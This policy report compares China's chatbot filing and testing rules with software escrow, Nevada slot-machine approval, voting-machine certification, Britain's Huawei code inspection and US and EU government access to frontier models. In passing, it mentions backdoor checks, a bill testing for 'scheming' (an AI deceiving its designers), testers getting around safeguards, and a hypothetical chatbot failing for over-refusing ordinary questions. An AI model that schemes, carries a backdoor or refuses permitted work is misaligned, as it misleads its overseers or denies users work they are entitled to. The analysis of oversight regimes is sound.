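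The standard lists 31 safety risks and requires companies to write three banks of questions. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks. The second needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the third needs at least 500 that it should not refuse. Companies must update all three banks at least once a month. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

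The training data must pass its own checks before the model answers any questions. A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, mainly content with any of the first 29 risks. The company then filters all the data and checks it again. The main tests of the data and the model's answers are as follows.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
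|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to the main bank, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
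| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

In a hypothetical example, the Shanghai chatbot's training data passes, and the company then tests the model's answers. People find 931 of 1,000 answers acceptable (93.1 percent), and software finds 918 acceptable (91.8 percent). The model refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97 percent), but it also refuses 21 of the 300 it should answer (7 percent). Because a model has to pass every part, this one fails for refusing too many questions it should answer.

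The company retrains the model to refuse less. The new version refuses only 12 of the ordinary questions, or 4 percent, but it also answers more of the forbidden ones. It refuses 283 of those and needed to refuse 285, so it fails again. A third version refuses 287 of the forbidden questions and 14 of the ordinary ones, and passes if its other scores are still high enough.

The limit on refusals applies to the third bank, which must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid politics altogether, because the chatbot has to answer most of these questions. The main test also penalizes answers that break the content rules.

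The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before filtering, so a company can't get a bad model to pass by blocking a long list of words. Officials using a test account presumably see the finished service, filters included, which means the two kinds of test together cover both the model and the product.

However, a model can have a high average score and still have a serious weakness. The main bank needs only 50 questions on incitement to subvert state power. If the bank had 2,000 questions, a model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 could still score 97.5 percent. The bank of questions to refuse needs only 20 on the same risk, and a model that answered all 20 would lose about 4 percentage points and still pass. An official with a test account would probably ask about this subject, which may be why the CAC does not rely on the company's scores.

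### What the 31 risks cover

The standard sorts the risks into five groups. The minimum number of questions roughly shows where a company has to put its effort.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions in the main bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
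| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

On a narrow count, three of the 31 risks are political: inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability. The same group has five more: promoting terrorism or extremism, promoting ethnic hatred, promoting violence or pornography, spreading false and harmful information, and any other content that the law prohibits. Officials could easily apply the last two to political speech, so a broad count would treat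 all eight as political content, as the group's heading does.

The other 23 are social harms, commercial harms or quality failures, and most would be familiar to a European regulator. None of the 31 mentions weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI.

A few entries come close. Officials could treat bomb-making instructions as promoting terrorism or as content that another law prohibits, and the list includes endangering someone's physical health. But a company could write all 2,000 questions without mentioning pathogens or malware. Testers also rely on prepared questions and don't try to draw out the model's full capabilities.

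### What the public record shows

China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered products by October 31, 2026, according to the notice the Cyberspace Administration of China published on November 20. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives figures of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so the totals rose by 497 and 520 in ten months.

Product registration has grown faster than service filing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that 48 services completed filing and 46 products completed registration in January and February. In September and October, 133 services completed filing and 224 products completed registration. Registration is the lighter procedure and has probably spared the CAC a good deal of testing, but its officials still have far more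 services to examine than in August 2024, when the total was 190.

The totals count services and products, so they are a poor guide to how many advanced models China has. Three of the services filed in September and October run on mobile phones, and one imitates a human companion. Foreign brands also appear in the filings. Apple completed one in November to extend Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline published alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The lists also show where the industry is located. In January, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported that the capital had more than 200 filed models, or 30 percent of the national total.

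Researchers have learned less from the entries themselves than from the user manual and from lawyers who had been through the filing process. Sheehan and Du read the first thirty algorithm filings, which the CAC published in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social media platform, described its list of trending searches as the sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

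The public lists also leave out models that officials have not accepted. The Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that the country had 305 models and that about 45 percent had completed filing, according to Bit Wise. The rest did not necessarily fail, since research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Without figures for applications, rejections and rounds of testing, outsiders cannot tell how strict the CAC is or whether it has become stricter.

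### Better safety or tighter content rules?

Filing lets Chinese officials stop a public chatbot before it launches, a power most Western regulators lack. There is good evidence that officials use this power to control content. The lawyers agreed that they do, the law requires filing based on a service's effect on public opinion, and companies have to submit their blocked keywords. Sheehan and Du similarly thought the earlier algorithm filings reinforced the Communist Party's role as the final judge of what counts as a risk.

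The case that filing also improves safety rests mostly on the standard's other requirements, any of which a government with no interest in censorship could reasonably impose. Companies must check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change what a model does) and audit the software they use for security holes. They must separate the computers that train a model from those that serve customers, monitor users' inputs for attacks, and repeat their safety assessment after important updates. They must also limit use by children and give users an easy way to keep their conversations out of training data.

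CSET's translators consider it unclear whether the government can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. For example, a company needs the consent of everyone whose personal information appears in its training data, unless another legal ground applies, and assessors check this by sampling at least 4,000 items. Few companies that train on large parts of the web could honestly meet that requirement.

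Newer rules on AI companions go further in protecting users from harm, whatever the conversation is about. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation explains that providers must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Providers must also issue a reminder to anyone who has chatted for more than two hours.

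The CAC does not publish test scores, so outsiders cannot check whether filed chatbots leak less personal data or give dangerous advice less often than others. The evidence that officials can shape what chatbots say about politics is clearer than the evidence that filing has prevented an accident.

One argument for registries is that officials learn from them, and the history of China's system supports it. Sheehan and Du expected the CAC to learn from the thin filings of 2022 what it didn't know, and to use them as a basis for demanding more. Within about two years, officials had gone from collecting short descriptions to testing chatbots before release. Critics of registries could cite the same history, because companies at first only had to submit a form after launch but later needed permission to launch.

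### Frontier risks in 2026

Chinese authorities have paid much more attention to catastrophic risks since the standard came out. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which administers the standard, also writes a broader AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260 wrote under the CAC's guidance and published in September, goes further. It warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and easier to carry out at scale. It also describes signs that AI is speeding up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. Preventing loss of control is now one of the framework's five principles.

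Other official statements from 2026 combine these dangers with political ones. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. The same month, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

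So far, little of this has become a test that a model must pass. The framework offers principles and guidelines. In July, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (confident but false answers), according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China noted that new guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, and that a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law imposed no new legal requirements.

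The firmest proposal concerns exports. On October 16 the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but would exempt access through an API. The draft would also ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict tools that use it to find software vulnerabilities. These rules would address some dangerous capabilities, but only in exports, so they would not add a cyberattack test for chatbots launched in China.

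That month, the Beijing developer Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was about to release with open weights, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported. GB/T 45654 would not have required this, but the company said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

Open-weight models are also hard to fit into the filing system. The standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface, and a company that only publishes model weights for download does not clearly do either. A model that a company uses only internally raises the same problem, because it has no public service to file. China's leaders have not settled how to treat open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight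 Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping both encouraged open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable in a July speech.

The government could add frontier risks to the existing system fairly quickly. TC260 could add weapons and cyberattacks to the list of risks, and companies would then have to write questions about them. But a few dozen extra questions would mostly test whether a model refuses obvious requests for help with a weapon, and would reveal very little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised on November 3 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. It also wants developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

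## How software escrow and code deposits work in other industries

Chinese officials question chatbots without holding the models behind them. In other industries, outsiders have held or inspected companies' code for decades. Businesses pay escrow agents to store software they depend on. Gambling regulators, election officials and a British security agency have instead wanted code to check whether a product does something it shouldn't.

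Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns the source code into a binary, a file that computers can run but people can hardly read. Customers usually get only the binary, so they can use the software but can't easily repair it or see how it works.

### Commercial escrow step by step

Commercial escrow has three parties, which EscrowTech's *Software Escrow Definition & Types Of Escrow* calls the owner, the beneficiary and the escrow agent. The owner is the software company, and the beneficiary is a customer with a license to use the binary. The owner and beneficiary agree on what to deposit, which must include the source code and may include documentation and build instructions. The owner then sends these materials to the agent.

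A deposit goes out of date as soon as the owner changes the product, so agreements usually require a new deposit after each major release or at fixed intervals. The escrow agent sees only what the owner sends, so it may not notice a skipped update.

The agreement also lists the release conditions, commonly that the owner goes bankrupt, closes down, or stops supporting the product despite having promised to. A customer who thinks one of these has happened writes to the agent, who forwards the claim to the owner. The owner typically has about ten business days to object. The agent hands over the deposit if the owner doesn't object, and otherwise usually keeps it until the two sides settle or an arbitrator or court decides. This keeps the agent neutral, but an owner who objects without good reason can delay the release for months.

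After release, the customer can normally maintain the software for its own use. The customer must keep the source code confidential and may not sell it. The owner keeps the copyright, and any buyer of the bankrupt company's assets can still sell the product to others.

### What each level of verification proves

An agent that only stores a sealed package can't tell whether its contents are usable, so agents sell checks at several levels. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists prices of $295 for an inventory of the files and $1,095 for an engineer's analysis. Escode's *Escrow Verification Services FAQ* describes its most demanding check, in which the agent rebuilds the program from the deposit and compares it with the one the customer is running.

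| Check | What the agent does | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| File listing | Opens the deposit and lists its files | The deposit contains files with plausible names | The files may be useless or belong to another product |
| Deposit analysis | Reads the documentation, looks at the source code and notes which outside components it needs | An engineer found nothing obviously missing | Nobody has tried to build the product |
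| Observed build | Watches the owner rebuild the product | The owner's staff can build it | They may rely on knowledge that they never wrote down |
| Independent build | Rebuilds the product in a new environment | An outsider can build it from the deposit | The customer may be running a different version |
| Binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt files with the customer's copy | The source code matches the program in use | The program may contain flaws or hidden functions |

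In Escode's *Standard Build Verification*, a consultant watches the owner build the software, while in its *Independent Build Verification*, the consultant builds it and records every fix the build needed. Only the independent build resembles what the customer would face after a bankruptcy, when the owner's engineers have gone.

These checks are designed to catch carelessness, because a software company may well forget a library or a password but has little reason to sabotage its own deposit. A regulator can't assume that the depositor is merely careless, and even the binary comparison would not show whether the program is safe.

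### Why bankruptcy law matters

A customer needs escrow most when its supplier is bankrupt, which may also put the license itself at risk. American law lets a bankrupt company's trustee reject an "executory" contract, which most courts define as one where both sides still have duties to perform. The law firm Fish & Richardson notes that intellectual property licenses usually meet this definition.

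In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a license for a metal-coating process, and the licensee, Lubrizol, lost the right to use the process. If a court had treated a software license the same way, the customer could have held the source code without any right to run it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the computer industry lobbied hardest for a change, and the US Congress effectively reversed the ruling in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

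When a bankruptcy trustee rejects a license, the customer can either treat the contract as terminated or keep its rights to the intellectual property and go on paying royalties, according to the text in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008). A customer that keeps those rights also keeps its rights under supplementary agreements, which should include escrow agreements, as Cooley's *When Worlds Collide* (2010) explains. Section 365(n) also forbids the trustee to interfere with a customer's contractual right to get the intellectual property from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

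The protection doesn't let customers force the bankrupt company to fix bugs or keep its servers running. According to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*, customers keep their rights only as they stood just before the bankruptcy case began, so they have no claim to anything the company creates afterwards.

Section 365(n) may not protect AI customers, for two further reasons. First, it covers trade secrets, patents and copyrighted works, among other things. The weights of a closed model probably count as a trade secret, but it is less clear that copyright protects numbers a machine learned. Second, many AI customers have no license to the weights. They pay for answers through an API, and a court might see that as a contract for a service, which the section does not cover. A customer that wants protection should therefore ask for a license to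 run the weights when signing the contract, even if it may use that license only after the weights are released from escrow.

### A hospital whose AI supplier fails

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge summaries from doctors' notes. A small company made the model by fine-tuning an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and it runs the model on its own servers. One Monday the company runs out of money and the servers stop. To run the model itself, the hospital needs a deposit that contains:

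- the fine-tuned weights that the service was using, and the key if the company encrypted them;
- the architecture, the tokenizer and the inference code, with the version of every software library;
- the system prompt and the filters;
- the code that connects the model to patient records;
- installation instructions, including the hardware required;
- permission to use any component that belongs to another company;
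- a set of invented patient notes, with the summaries that the live service wrote from them.

The invented notes are easy to forget, but without them the hospital can't tell whether it has restored the same service. A wrong setting might produce summaries that read well but leave out a patient's allergies.

The weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Two AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold them, leaving 20 gigabytes for handling requests. A busy hospital might want four chips, which would cost about $8,800 a month if each rents for $3 an hour. The hospital can probably afford the hardware, but it may have more trouble finding someone who knows how to set it up.

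The delay is a bigger problem. If the agreement gives the owner ten business days to object, the hospital waits at least two weeks for the deposit. Doctors would have to write their own summaries during that time, unless the hospital had also paid for a standby copy. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI*, an article supplied by the escrow company EscrowSure, says many organizations can manage without a critical system for only hours. Escode's *What Is Software Escrow* describes a form of escrow for hosted software that prioritizes access to the live system over stored code, which would suit this hospital better.

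Even after a successful restoration, nobody is improving the hospital's model. The hospital could keep using it for months, but the summaries would gradually become less reliable as new drugs appeared and guidelines changed. Retraining would need the company's training data, which may include records from other hospitals that the company had no right to pass on.

### What escrow agents offer for AI

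By 2026 several escrow agents were advertising escrow for AI. Escode describes a deposit of weights, training schemas and hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training). Codekeeper's *What Is AI Escrow* lists more items, including old versions of the model, training data and login credentials. In *AI Escrow*, Codekeeper offers to copy each part of a customer's AI system into encrypted storage every day.

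Codekeeper says it works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, as well as Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Anyone can store the weights of a Llama model, but a company that builds an app on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic has no weights to deposit. The company could deposit its prompts, settings and surrounding code. This would help a customer if the company failed, but not if OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew the model.

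The checks also prove less than their names suggest. Codekeeper issues a monthly certificate after automatically checking which agreed materials are in the vault, a check roughly equivalent to the file listing in the table. On its more expensive plans, AI agents rebuild the deposit in a sealed environment whenever the customer asks, and a successful run earns a "Recoverability Certificate". A successful rebuild is good evidence that ordinary software can be recovered, but the buyer of a model should also ask whether anyone loaded the weights onto suitable hardware and compared the answers with those of the live service.

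All these descriptions come from companies that sell escrow. Their accounts of what a customer could lose are reasonable, and EscrowSure's list of prompts, custom weights and integrations matches what the hospital would lose. Better evidence would be a case where a customer got the model running from the deposit after its AI supplier failed.

### Slot machines in Nevada

Slot machines run on software, and someone could cheat players or the casino by changing a few lines of code. Nevada therefore approves machines before casinos may use them. State law, as published in Justia's *2020 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2020), requires the Gaming Control Board to keep a list of approved devices, and anyone who runs an unapproved one can face disciplinary action.

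A manufacturer first takes the machine to a private testing laboratory registered by Nevada. It then applies to the state with the materials listed in the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026), including the laboratory's certification, the mathematics behind every payout, hardware diagrams and a technical description signed under penalty of perjury. It also pays at least $13,000 in advance for a review that costs $200 an hour. Officials can also demand two working machines, take them apart and destroy components.

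The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires the laboratory to attest that the source code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the production software it tested. The laboratory also records a hash of every applicable file as it would appear after installation, so an inspector can calculate the hashes on a machine in a casino and compare them with the approved ones. The Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) also requires the machine to check its own control programs.

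The default hash method is SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle use this technique to get a harmless file approved and then install a harmful one. The regulation lets officials approve another method, such as SHA-256, which has no known weakness of this kind.

Nevada's reviewers have an advantage over AI testers because they can calculate much of what they need to establish. A machine's theoretical payout must be at least 75 percent of the money wagered, on every type of bet. If the payout table and random number generator together return 82 cents on the dollar, the machine meets this requirement.

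Even so, an insider has abused the system. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer who looked for flaws in gambling software for the Gaming Control Board, altered slot machines so that they paid out after someone inserted coins in a particular pattern. He also used his knowledge of the source code, which the state had given him for his job, to predict the numbers in an electronic keno game. The police caught him in 1995, after an accomplice tried to collect a $100,000 prize in Atlantic City.

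Outsiders have also beaten slot machines whose software nobody had altered. In 2014 a group based in St. Petersburg won money from casinos in Missouri and elsewhere after working out how an older model generated its random numbers. Those machines could have passed every hash check, because the weakness was in the genuine software.

Manufacturers also need approval for changes and must submit new hashes with them. For online gambling, Nevada now lets companies release some minor updates once they notify the Board, as long as they complete the full submission, with a laboratory's certification, within 180 days. To stop cheating or fix a malfunction, a company can get emergency approval first and submit the change to the laboratory within 15 days.

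Officials also control what the machines show. Regulation 14 bans themes that are obscene, that offensively portray people because of their race or religion, or that are otherwise contrary to the state's public policy. The same office therefore checks whether a machine is fair and its pictures are acceptable in a single approval process.

### Voting systems in the United States

Voting machines go through a similar process, though federal certification is voluntary and each state decides whether to require it. The manufacturer gives a federally accredited laboratory the machines, documentation and source code. The laboratory reviews the code, then compiles it in a clean environment to produce what officials call the "trusted build". It records the build's hashes and sends a copy of the build to an approved archive. Local officials can then compare the software on their machines with the trusted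 build, often using a tool from the manufacturer.

California showed in 2003 why it is necessary to compare the software in use with the version that was approved. Auditors working for the secretary of state found that Diebold, a voting machine manufacturer, had installed uncertified software in all 17 counties that used its machines. They could discover this without reading any code, by checking which version each county was running.

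In 2007 California hired teams of computer scientists to attack voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia and to read their source code. All three systems had passed official testing, which mainly checked them against a written standard, but the teams found serious flaws in each. A virus could spread from one Diebold machine to others across a county. The secretary of state withdrew the systems' approvals and then restored them with strict conditions.

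Some US states require voting machine manufacturers to place source code in escrow. When North Carolina introduced this rule in 2005, Diebold objected that its machines used software from other companies, including Microsoft Windows, which it had no right to deposit. Diebold left the state's market rather than comply. An AI company that has built its product on someone else's closed model could reasonably make the same objection.

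Election officials can check a result without relying on the software by counting paper ballots that voters marked or verified. After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand. The count turned up several thousand ballots that counties had missed the first time, but it confirmed the winner, so any flaw in the code had not changed who won.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei's code

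Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied equipment for Britain's phone and broadband networks, and officials worried about what might be in it. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where its code was inspected. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff there needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the program of work.

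Huawei supplied source code and hardware to the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), whose staff searched them for weaknesses. The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018. That year it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. The issues included default passwords and memory errors in software that outsiders could reach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

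The inspectors also had to show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Phone companies installed binaries on equipment such as base stations, and the inspectors couldn't tell by looking at a binary whether it came from the source code they had read. To check, they had to compile the source themselves and compare the result with the installed binary. If the files matched, the inspectors had examined the right code. If they didn't, the cause could be a hidden change or something innocent, such as the compiler inserting the date or a folder name, or arranging the same instructions differently.

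For this reason, the centre aimed for "binary equivalence", meaning that the two versions could differ as long as the inspectors could explain every difference. To achieve this, the inspectors needed the same source files, libraries, compiler and settings that Huawei had used in China.

Huawei's own methods made this very difficult. Its build computers still contained leftovers from earlier projects. Some compilers produced different output from the same source, and others changed their output according to the machine's settings. Components with the same version number differed significantly. Huawei did manage a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British company could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their equipment. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the inspected source code was exactly what had produced the software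 in use.

A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *annual report 2020* showed progress, recording equivalence for eight product builds. But each still took a special project rather than resulting from Huawei's normal software process. The centre also had to examine five versions of one 5G base station, because Britain's four phone companies were not all running the same code.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* described further progress on the equivalence of source code and binaries but no overall improvement in product quality. This supports the board's 2019 warning that linking source to binary gives no assurance of quality or security. An inspector who establishes the link learns only that any flaws in the source code are also in the network.

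The centre's ties to Huawei caused some trouble, though less than critics might expect. Ernst & Young audited its independence every year and was broadly satisfied. In 2020, however, the hardware for six of the centre's nine requests arrived late, and a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. American sanctions also made it harder for the centre to get tools.

The centre normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In 2019, however, it delayed giving Huawei the full details of one nationally significant vulnerability so that the British side could deal with it first. The delay was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that a government agency knew for a time about a serious flaw that Huawei could not yet fix.

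Despite this arrangement, the British government decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions were forcing Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC doubted that it could still vouch for some of the products. The government has since closed the oversight committee, as TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported. A decade of inspection found many faults for phone companies to fix and gave officials good reason to distrust Huawei's engineering, but it could not prove that the equipment contained no deliberate backdoor.

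### What carries over to AI models

The independent build is probably the most useful practice to borrow from software escrow. For a model, the custodian would load the deposit onto new hardware without the developer's help, run a fixed set of prompts and compare the outputs with recorded ones. A regulator that skipped this test might discover during an emergency that the deposit lacked a file needed to run the model, such as the tokenizer.

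Matching the deposited file to the one in use should be easier for weights than it was for Huawei's software. Weights are run without being compiled, so the two files' hashes should match, though showing which file a remote server is running is a separate technical problem. A difficulty like Huawei's does arise in training. To confirm that a particular dataset produced the weights, an inspector would have to repeat the training at enormous cost, and small differences in how chips round numbers could still produce a different file.

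Reading the deposit works poorly for model weights. The staff in Banbury could find a default password in source code because a programmer had written it there, but nobody can yet read a trillion weights and list what the model can do. Inspectors have to run and test the model, and they have no equivalent of Nevada's 75 percent rule for deciding when it is safe enough, or of paper ballots to count afterwards.

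Escrow and regulatory deposits also have different purposes. Escrow is meant to keep a customer's service going, so the hospital would be happy with a deposit that reproduced its model exactly, dangerous abilities included. A regulator wants the deposit in order to find those abilities. It would often need access while the developer was in business and objecting, whereas commercial escrow normally releases the deposit when the developer has failed. Letting the owner block release until a court had ruled would be fair in a contract dispute but could make the deposit useless after a serious accident. The license would also have to change from one that lets a hospital use the model in its daily work to one that lets an inspector test and alter it, but do nothing else with it.

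AI developers also change their products more often than slot machine makers do. A regulator that reviewed every new system prompt before release would soon have a backlog. Nevada's rule for online gambling suggests a compromise in which developers notify the regulator immediately of minor changes and get approval before making major ones. The hard part would be deciding which changes are minor, because even one new tool can matter.

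Nevada also has an appeals process, which both of the American registry proposals lack. A manufacturer that loses its approval must receive the reasons, and it has 20 days to ask the full Board for a review. It can then appeal to the state's Gaming Commission and finally to court. The revocation stays in force during the appeals to protect the public.

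## How governments and outside evaluators get access to frontier models

Governments and outside testers get access to frontier models through a mix of laws, voluntary agreements and invitations to work inside AI companies. No American official has as clear a legal power to demand a model's weights as Nevada's officials have to demand a slot machine and take it apart.

| Route | Who gets access | What the developer provides | When | Penalty for refusing |
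|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), not enacted | US Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights and technical details, on request | Before deployment | At least $1 million a day, and no lawful deployment |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Access through an API or other technical means, including source code | Since August 2, 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
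| Agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Department of Commerce | Models to test, some with reduced safeguards | Before and after release | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | US federal agencies | Access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None in the order |
| Embedded evaluators | Nonprofits and private firms | Internal models, records and tools, on the developer's premises | During training and internal use | None |

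### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The strongest of these proposals is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and supply whatever the department needed, which could include the weights, the underlying code, the training data, the software that runs the model and details of its architecture. With these, the department could probably run the model without the developer's help.

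A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, a hundred times the penalty for going a year without a registration statement under the FRONTIER Act. For a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, that minimum would be about 22 percent of average annual revenue.

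The department would test for dangers including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators. Its testers would have to use methods at least as good as those real attackers would likely use to get around a model's safeguards.

However, developers would only have to take part in the tests and hand over what the department requested, so a company could still release a model that had done badly. Officials might be able to delay a release by asking for more material, because the bill gives them no deadline for finishing the tests. The department would give the company a report and recommend ways to contain the risks. Within 360 days of enactment, it would also have to propose a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements.

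MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill but criticizes it for not requiring developers to disclose anything before they start training a model or begin using it internally. MIRI is a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Under the bill, a company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to begin a training run, so officials could arguably request material early if they knew about the model. But the bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, and a company could say that an unfinished model doesn't qualify.

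The bill also has no rules on where the department would store the weights, how long it could keep them or which other agencies could use them. A developer that thought a request went too far would have no special procedure for contesting it, unlike a slot machine manufacturer in Nevada. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The EU's power to evaluate models

Outside China, the EU has the strongest power already in force. Since August 2, 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate those models. The office can do this to check whether a provider is obeying the Act, if the provider's documents have not settled the question, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

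The Commission must give its reasons for requesting access and set a deadline. It can ask for access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that a copy of the weights is a suitable technical means, but the provider would probably reply that an API is enough.

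If a company with €10 billion in annual turnover refused access, the EU could fine it up to €300 million. The American bill sets a minimum penalty that rises every day the refusal lasts. Ignoring exchange rates, that minimum would reach the EU maximum after 300 days. A company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the EU fine.

Providers can release a model before it is evaluated. If the office later finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though this would do little about copies people had already downloaded. The evaluation power also covers open-weight models. The Act exempts their developers from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

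### Voluntary testing by CAISI

In the United States, testing still depends mostly on developers' consent. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, has agreements with five developers. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

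Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards. This lets its testers learn more about what a model could do if someone got around its refusals, whereas a Chinese official with a test account mostly learns what a chatbot refuses to say.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which might mean running a copy of the model on government computers with no internet connection. But a developer could install the model there and still keep control of it. The Decoder does not mention any company handing over weights.

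The agreements have limits that more testing would not fix. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore can't count on learning how a model did or on every developer taking part. A company that disliked the results could presumably stop cooperating.

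Officials might be able to demand more under older laws. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while the 2023 executive order was in force, considers the Defense Production Act one of the more promising options. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defense, and the 2023 order apparently relied on it to collect reports from AI developers. Officials have mostly used the section to survey industries. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush objected that using this power to collect data from companies in peacetime would intrude on their owners and workers.

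It is unclear whether a power to collect information would cover a complete copy of a model. Congress also has to renew the Act periodically, and the version LawAI described ran only until September 2025. LawAI concludes that existing laws cannot support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models.

### The June executive order

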